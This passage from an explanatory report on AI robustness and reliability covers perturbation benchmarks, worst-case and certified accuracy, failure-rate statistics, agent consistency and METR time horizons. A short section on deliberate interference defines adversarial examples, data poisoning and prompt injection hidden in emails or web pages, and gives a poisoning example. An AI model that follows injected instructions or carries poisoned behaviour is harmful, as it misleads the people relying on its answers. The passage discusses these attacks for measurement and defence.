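Testers can alter data themselves instead of waiting for natural changes. The best-known early example is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Because the original labels still apply to the corrupted photographs, testers get a large labelled test set without having to label the images again. They can also compare results across the levels to see whether a model's performance declines gradually or collapses at some point.

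However, testing a model on artificial corruptions is a poor substitute for testing it on real changes. Taori and colleagues included the ImageNet-C corruptions among their conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes at most weakly predicted robustness on naturally different photographs. If the X-ray supplier shows that its model tolerates added noise, the hospital still learns little about how the model will perform on the new scanner, which may also differ in contrast, resolution and the way it frames the chest. To measure that, the hospital needs labelled images from the new scanner.

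### Reworded and reformatted questions

Tests of language models follow the same pattern. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes seven families of change, each with five levels of severity. The families include misspellings, growing amounts of irrelevant text, and instructions that contradict the task. In these three, the correct answer stays the same, so a stable model should give it at every level.

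Adding noise to a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but a careless rewording can change a question's meaning, so testers have to check their changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 100 samples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts reviewed smaller samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. The question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

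*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) is one of the studies closest to everyday office use. Researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company, tested 11 language models on four tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a chat with a support agent, answering questions from reference documents, and extracting details from a request into a form. They built the material around 420 IT problems, such as a proxy that blocks file synchronisation, then altered one thing at a time and ran everything five times.

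To compute their score, the testers first use a language model to judge whether the answer to the altered prompt differs in content from the answer to the original. If it does, they check whether the quality differs too, for instance because one summary is less complete. If 50 of 100 answers change in content and 15 of those 50 also change in quality, the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.85, or 85 out of 100.

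The researchers also gave each model the same prompt twice. A perfectly repeatable model would score 100. The average was 94.3, so in roughly six cases out of 100 an answer changed in both content and quality although the prompt had not. Anyone who ignored this baseline would wrongly attribute that variation to the rewording.

| What the testers changed | Average score | Drop from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
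| Nothing (same prompt twice) | 94.3 | – |
| Spelling, punctuation, spacing, tone or wording | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Format of the answer, such as a table-like data format in place of free text | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Language of the material and of the answer, with English instructions | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Language of the whole task | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the sections in the prompt | 76.3 | 18.0 |

Moving the sections of a prompt around lowered scores more on average than translating it, but the effect varied widely between models. Reordering lowered the score of GPT-5.2, the best model overall, by about two points from its own baseline, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, the worst, by about 29. Size did not explain the gap. Ministral 3 8B has about as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion) and came third overall, ahead of a model with 120 billion. But a model with a high overall score can still do poorly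 in a particular output format. Ministral scored only 58 when it had to answer in YAML, compared with 92 in JSON, another common data format.

This score is a flawed measure of robustness because it counts a change in quality in either direction, so a model loses points even if its summaries improve after a rewording. It therefore measures consistency more than the ability to keep a stated level of performance, and the drops in the table are not losses of accuracy. Another weakness is that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated the material and judged the answers for three of the four tasks, and was also one of the models tested, ranking second. Nobody checked the machine translations of the case material, so some of the apparent weakness in other languages may come from faulty translation.

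Romanou and colleagues measured accuracy directly, with multiple-choice questions that have one correct answer. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the parameters. They grouped the changes into four kinds and recorded the drop in accuracy from the most damaging change of each kind.

| Points of accuracy lost | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra characters around the question | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
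|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The effect was not confined to small models, but these figures don't show how the best current systems behave, because newer models have replaced both commercial ones and the researchers ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as it allows. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, it made fewer mistakes overall, but its average loss from the three most damaging changes to words shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

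A loss of a few points matters most when a buyer compares models that are only a few points apart. Applying a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Real users also combine changes. When the researchers applied two at once to the model Qwen3 8B, some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first. Bogavelli and colleagues tested every change in isolation, so their figures may understate the effect of a misspelled request in an unusual layout.

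The evidence on paraphrasing conflicts. Romanou and colleagues found that it hardly hurt any model except GPT-5. But *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that replacing words lowered accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and that the drop was highly significant for 22 of the 23 language models tested. On a reading comprehension test, replacing words lowered F1 by 3.4 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 2.7. The results may differ partly because Romanou and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase the questions. They suggest that this may have made the questions more uniform and so easier for other language models.

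A robustness claim evidently needs a more precise description of the change than "rewording". *perturber* (2026) argues more broadly that each research team writes its own software for introducing typos or extra spaces, and that small differences between these programs make the results impossible to compare. It offers a shared catalogue of 68 precisely defined changes. If testers adopt it, two reports of "robust to typos" could at least refer to the same typos. Testers would still need to agree on the number of typos per question and on how much loss is acceptable.

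### Average case and worst case

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model, each in five wordings. The model answers 80 of the questions correctly in every wording, and the other 20 correctly in four wordings out of five. Its *average-case* accuracy, over all 500 answers, is 96%. Its *worst-case* accuracy, which counts a question only if the model gets every wording right, is 80%.

The average is the better guide when the wordings are about as common in the test as in real use and all errors are about equally serious. The worst case is more suitable when people can keep trying until the system fails, or when a single failure would be very serious. It also gives a lower bound, since the model scores at least 80% whichever of the tested wordings are used. But the worst-case score tends to fall as the tester adds wordings. With 50 wordings per question instead of five, the same model might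 answer far fewer questions correctly in every wording, so a worst-case figure means little without the full list of changes.

The losses in Romanou and colleagues' table fall between the two. They picked out the most damaging kind of change in each group but averaged its effect over all the questions. A stricter test would count a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly under each kind of change. If typos made a model fail on some questions and extra spaces made it fail on others, this test would show a larger loss. The video test that Taori and colleagues used applies the stricter rule by grading each model on the frame it handles worst in each stretch of film. No one has tampered with the frames, so a worst-case test doesn't require an attacker.

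Romanou and colleagues also report a *brittleness score*, which is the share of the variation in a model's results that arises because the model answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The rest of the variation arises because some questions are harder for the model than others. The score was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues tested each version of a question only once, so the score also includes any random variation between identical runs, which Bogavelli and colleagues' baseline suggests is not negligible.

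This score needs to be interpreted as carefully as the retained share. The model in the example has a brittleness of 83% because most of the small variation in its results comes from wording. A model that always answered the same 50 questions correctly and the other 50 incorrectly would score 0%, the best possible result, despite an accuracy of 50%. Brittleness describes where a model's errors come from but doesn't measure how many it makes. A buyer who wants a single figure would do better to use worst-case accuracy.

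### Deliberate interference

An attacker searches for the changes that do most harm, so average performance is of little use for predicting the result. European law files protection against such attempts under cybersecurity, but here they count as tests of robustness. There are several kinds of interference:

- An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often in a way that people don't notice, to make a model give a wrong answer.
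- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data that developers use to build a model, so that the finished model misbehaves.
- *Prompt injection* is the placing of instructions in text that a language model processes, so that the model follows them in place of its proper task. The text may come from the user or from a document, email or web page that the system reads.

Some researchers use "adversarial robustness" to include resistance to attempts to copy a model or reconstruct its training data. These attacks can do serious harm, but they needn't affect the system's answers, so the definition of robustness used here excludes them.

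A claim about deliberate interference needs a *threat model* instead of a list of changes. Owotogbe and colleagues define a threat model as the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. For a doctored X-ray, it might allow an attacker to alter the stored image slightly but not to touch the model or the hospital's network.

To quantify how slightly an image has been altered, researchers treat it as a list of brightness values and measure the distance between the original and the altered version. One common measure is the largest change to any single value. Another is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Taori and colleagues used both. In one of their tests, no brightness value could change by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255, which is practically invisible.

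A model f is *locally robust* at an input x if it gives the same output for every input within a distance ε of x:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This definition covers one input and doesn't mention the correct answer. A model that wrongly clears an X-ray with a tumour is locally robust at that image if it also clears every slightly altered copy. To judge a model as a whole, researchers bring in the correct answer y and a loss L, a number that grows with the seriousness of the error. The *worst-case expected loss* is

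E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each input, one finds the permitted change δ that produces the largest loss, and averages these losses over all inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, either as they are or after a permitted change. The average-case version replaces the maximum with an average over random changes. Developers can also train a model to keep the worst-case loss low, although this often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

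The two versions can differ greatly. A very simple model might multiply each of the 50,176 brightness values in a small X-ray (224 by 224 pixels) by a weight and add up the results, with all the weights equal in size. If each value moves up or down at random by the same tiny amount, most of the effects cancel out. If every change instead pushes the total the same way, the combined effect is typically 224 times as large, the square root of the number of values. Real models are more complicated, but this is one reason a model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a carefully chosen change too small to see.

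Testers usually can't find the exact worst case, because they can't try every permitted change, but they can estimate it in two ways. One is to search for damaging changes. Each one they find proves a weakness, but a failed search proves little. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares image classifiers this way, using a fixed ε and a standard set of attacks. Defences tested only against fixed attacks tend to look stronger than they are. The other way is to look for a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the answer. If a classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly under every attack tried, and testers can prove that no permitted change alters the correct answer for 55 of them, its worst-case accuracy on those 100 images is between 55% and 70%.

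### What a certified radius guarantees

*Randomized smoothing* is a widely used way of obtaining such proofs for large models. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation σ sets how strong it is. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than the following straight-line distance can alter the result:

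R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

R is the *certified radius*. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Such a variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula works because, when an attacker moves the input by a small distance d, the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the probability of the winning answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 can reduce it from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, where another answer could tie with it.

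More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. Raising σ to 1 would double the radius to 1.28 if p stayed the same. But stronger noise makes the image harder to classify, and if p falls to 0.7 as a result, the radius shrinks to about 0.52.

Testers summarise the results for a whole test set as *certified accuracy*, the share of inputs for which the answer is correct and the radius is at least some chosen size. The radius alone guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to the original model. It holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty, because testers estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies.

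The certified radius is also small. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a distance of 0.64 in a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray allows an attacker to change one pixel by 64% of the full range, or every pixel by about 0.3%, which is less than one step on a 0–255 scale. If a new scanner brightens the whole image by 1% of the range, the distance is 2.24, more than three times the certified radius. The software may well handle such an image correctly, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover slight rotations or different cropping, which change many brightness values by a large amount even though a radiologist would barely notice them.

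Distance is an even poorer guide for text. A hidden instruction in an email may be only one sentence long, but there is no natural scale on which it counts as a small change, so a certificate of this kind has little bearing on prompt injection. It offers no protection against data poisoning either. If someone tampered with the training data so that the model labels scans of a certain kind of tumour as healthy, the model may make this mistake very consistently, and the certified radius around each wrong answer may be large.

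## How reliability is defined and measured

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Unlike the robustness measures above, it applies to a period of time. X-ray software with a reliability of 99% over a ten-hour night shift gets through an average of 99 shifts in 100 without failing. A hospital needs this figure to estimate how often the software will fail in a year of ordinary shifts, when nobody has changed the scanner or tampered with the images.

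Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For software that flags tumours on X-rays, a failure might be a crash, a missed tumour or a flag that appears too late to help, and each has its own rate. They also count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, and count it as a success when a system notices that its evidence is incomplete and refers the case to a person. The rule on referrals needs a limit, because software that referred every X-ray to a radiologist would never record a failure.

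### Failure rates

The simplest model assumes that the *failure rate* λ, the average number of failures per hour, never changes. The probability of getting through t hours without a failure is then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

If the X-ray software crashes once every 1,000 hours on average, λ is 0.001. The probability of running without a crash is 99% for a shift, 49% for a 30-day month and about 0.02% for a year. It is only 37% for 1,000 hours, but a buyer could easily misread a supplier's accurate claim of a 1,000-hour mean time between failures as a promise of 1,000 trouble-free hours.

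Software has its faults from the start rather than developing them through wear, and it fails when an input happens to trigger one (Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). Suppose each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure and the system receives K inputs an hour. The probability of surviving t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is almost exactly exp(−Kpt), so the failure rate λ equals Kp. For an image reader, p is often more useful than λ, because λ changes with the number of images received per hour.

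This formula assumes an unchanging environment, which AI systems often don't have. Hospitals buy new scanners, and suppliers update their models. Pan and colleagues say that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the documents it searches or the tools it uses change.

The formula also requires failures to be independent, but AI errors tend to cluster. If the X-ray software misreads images of patients with pacemakers, one such patient who needs daily X-rays can produce a week of failures. Clustering also weakens backup systems. Suppose a hospital runs two models that each miss 1% of tumours. If their errors are independent, both miss the same tumour only once in 10,000 tumours. But if both were trained on the same images and overlook the same faint tumours, the pair may still miss 1%. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed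 together.

Even a count of failures is hard to interpret without a record of how much the system was used. Ten missed tumours would be a much worse result among 1,000 patients with cancer than among a million. Pan and colleagues complain that incident reports rarely include the amount of use, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a tester runs a system on n independent cases and sees no failures. This doesn't prove that the failure probability is zero, but it does make a high one unlikely. If the true probability is p, the system passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough cases that a system with p of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

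0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure probability.

| Claimed failure probability | Trials needed, with no failures, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 1-in-1,000 claim from about 3,000 to about 4,700. If the developers fix the fault instead, they have a new system and must restart the count of trials from zero. Even at 95% confidence, a system that only just misses the target still passes about one time in 20, so a supplier who tests 20 slightly inadequate versions can expect one of them to pass.

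The trials must also be independent and relevant to the claim. If 3,000 X-rays come from 100 patients, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which support only a claim that the failure probability is below 3%. If the supplier claims that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 tumours, only patients with tumours count as trials. If 1% of the population has tumours, finding 3,000 such patients requires screening about 300,000 people.

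### Why testing alone cannot reach aviation's targets

The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

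Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times as strict, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. If testers run ten copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. One is for developers to repair each fault they find, track how quickly the failure rate falls and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But faults become rarer as the program improves, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

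Developers can also have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a majority fails about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, it could be as high as 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts, evidently because separate teams make some of the same mistakes.

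Testing can't confirm that versions of highly reliable software fail independently, though it can disprove independence for mediocre software. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

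Later writers on software reliability largely agree. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

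The argument is strongest for systems such as flight controls, which receive many inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each answer in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the aviation target in 1.3 years. X-ray software partly shares this advantage, because a computer can rerun a year of images in far less than a year. But testers also need to know the right answers, and radiologists can't label images that quickly.

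Most AI agents fall far short of these targets. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, so it can carry out a task in several steps. If an agent fails one task in ten, a few dozen trials will reveal the problem, but it is harder to find out whether it always fails on the same tasks.

### Running the same task several times

Many tests run each task once and report the average success rate. This average doesn't distinguish an erratic agent, which has a 90% chance of success on every task, from a consistent one that always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

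| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a task succeeds at least once in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Chance that a task succeeds in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.0 |

The erratic agent has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. The metric *pass@k* is the share of tasks completed at least once in k runs, and *pass^k* is the share completed in all k runs. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works may prefer the erratic agent, but an airline whose agent handles the same refund request from five customers needs all five answers to be right.

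*Outcome consistency* is a score that Rabanser and colleagues use to measure this difference. They run each task several times, record the share of successes p̂ and average the following over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 in the long run. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

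With few runs, the score also overstates how consistent erratic agents are, because a few lucky successes look the same as real consistency. In a test with five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score about 0.2 instead of zero. Testers can reduce this bias with more runs, but at a higher cost.

### Confidence and calibration

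A consistent agent is easy to manage only if its users know which tasks it fails. They may learn this from experience, or the agent may estimate its chance of success. That estimate should be well calibrated, meaning that if an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks, it should succeed on about 80 of them.

To measure calibration, testers sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence. In each group b, they compare the average confidence c̄ with the actual success rate ȳ, then weight the gap by the group's share of all N tasks:

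calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and solves 54 of them, so its confidence matches its success rate. On another 40 tasks it reports 70% confidence but solves 20, or 50%, a gap of 20 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the tasks gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

If the erratic or the consistent agent reports 90% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which tasks it is likely to fail and so which results to check. Testers therefore also measure *discrimination*, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. They score it with AUROC, which is also used in disease screening. An agent that always reports 90% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

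The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that a higher score is better. The agent that always reports 90% scores 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.91. This looks excellent for an agent that can't identify any of its failures, so a buyer should also ask for the discrimination figure.

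### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They reviewed safety standards from aviation, nuclear power, railways and other industries, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers calculated them |
|---|---|---|
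| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Compared five runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changes of data format, rewording | Measured the retained share of accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task and compared this with the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Had a language model look for broken rules and errors and rate how serious they were |

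The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used as the measure of predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Robustness is part of reliability here, as it is in ISO/IEC's quality models.

None of the twelve metrics includes a period of time or a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their metrics as a working substitute. They argue that the engineering definition requires agreement on what counts as failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these yet. Pan and colleagues keep the stated period and adapt the older methods to AI. Their approach seems feasible for an airline that knows which requests its agent will receive, but much less feasible for a general assistant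 that may have to use any website.

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. A task succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. The second, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code.

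The researchers ran each task five times. They turned off random word choice where the model allowed it, although small numerical differences on the servers can still change an answer. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each prompt in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They also simulated tool failures and changed details such as date formats.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more routes to a solution. Models that reason step by step were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability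 also improved less than their accuracy.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but the detailed results in the appendix are weaker. On the airline tasks, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement. For most models, setting aside the least confident answers helped no more than setting aside answers at random, so an airline would gain almost nothing by sending those cases to its staff. On GAIA, most models had some ability to identify their own failures, but recent models were not noticeably better at it, and some were worse.

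Rewording the prompts did little harm to most leading models on the airline tasks but caused pronounced drops for several on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline's small set of possible actions limits the damage from a misunderstanding, whereas misreading a GAIA question can lead an agent to run the wrong web search.

Most models handled simulated tool failures almost perfectly, but the test was probably much milder than it sounds. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the code outline in the paper's appendix, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the tests ran that way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

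Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The severity scores make the remaining errors look milder than the judge, GPT-4o, rated them. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8, which includes exposure of personal data, as "high". The scoring formula treats these ratings as "medium" and gives them half the maximum weight.

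The small number of airline tasks limits what the study can show about individual models. If an agent solves 70% of 26 tasks, the margin of error can be as much as 18 percentage points. Running each task five times doesn't add new tasks, so it can't remove this uncertainty. The general trend is more credible than the ranking of models with similar scores, because it appears across many models and both benchmarks.

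Rabanser and colleagues also caution that they used only one software framework per benchmark to connect the models to their tools, and that another might give different results. They turned off random word choice, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy. Errors in a benchmark can also distort reliability scores. When the researchers left out the 24 faulty airline tasks, consistency did not reliably improve, but calibration clearly did, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

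### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately while agents are imperfect, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept it for perfect agents, since an agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence each time. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests.

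The difference between the two hypothetical agents shrinks quickly as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, the chance of five successes in a row is 59% for the erratic agent and 90% for the consistent one. At 99% accuracy, the figures are 95% and 99%, and at 99.9% they are 99.5% and 99.9%. So the objection is reasonable for narrow tasks on which an agent almost never fails. It does not apply to robustness, because near-perfect accuracy with one wording of a question doesn't guarantee the same with another.

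The objection also exposes a weakness in the metrics. Some of them can rise with accuracy alone, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent of it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every task and always reports that chance as its confidence. As its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its long-run outcome consistency rises from 0 to 0.64 and its Brier-based score from 0.75 to 0.91, even though its failures are just as unpredictable as before. If anything, this strengthens the study's main finding, since better accuracy alone should have raised some of these scores.

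A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights of the metrics or leave some out. They also think the necessary level of reliability depends on supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds unsupervised.

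### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a required success rate in its best-known measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, by how long skilled people take to complete them. METR runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from this human completion time. The *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

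The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task for a person, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P(t) reaches 0.8.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its time horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 3 hours at 80%. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% must therefore give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

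The difference would be smaller if every hour of a task carried the same risk of failure. A model whose success rate fell to 50% at 16 hours would then still succeed 80% of the time at about 5 hours. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that some fairly short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length. METR's results for an older model, GPT-5, fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was therefore at least about 0.67, whereas a 50% chance of success on every task would give a long-run score of zero.

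Many uses need a success rate far above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Extending its curve from Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours and 80% horizon of 3 hours would give a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while assuming a constant failure rate would give 14 minutes. There are so few relevant tasks that the choice of formula determines the result. METR (2026) estimates that a proper measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A tester also needs about 300 trials without a failure to claim a failure probability below 1 in 100.

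The published horizons are uncertain too. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks, so the 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. The 80% figure lies within the measurable range, but METR's simple curve can't fit the 50% and 80% points separately. METR says it hasn't adopted a more flexible curve partly because the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought". The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

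Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, it is also hard to tell where in that range a weaker model's success rate drops below 80%. The 3-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview lies outside that range.

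People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be an unfair standard. The forum article *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But METR describes its testers as similar to new hires or freelancers with little knowledge of the project, so a company would learn little from this measure about how a model compares with its experienced staff.

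In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Reliability is harder to measure on such tasks because people must first agree on what counts as success.

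Data from companies' own work may give a better idea of reliability in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from figures published by OpenAI that its models' 80% horizon on real internal research is far shorter, and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, than forecasts based on METR's results suggest. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, so his comparison may not hold for every developer. His finding does not contradict METR's measurements, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real projects often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. To learn what its own agent can do four times out of five, a company would have to define failure for its own tasks and run them repeatedly.

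## How resilience is defined and measured

Resilience is the ability to limit the loss of function in a disruption and to recover from it. A hospital can use reliability figures to estimate how often its X-ray software will fail, but it needs measures of resilience to estimate how much work will stop and for how long. This definition of resilience is broader than the Expert Group's "resilience to attack", and it differs from Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which uses "resilient" for both faults and attacks.

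### What the definitions include

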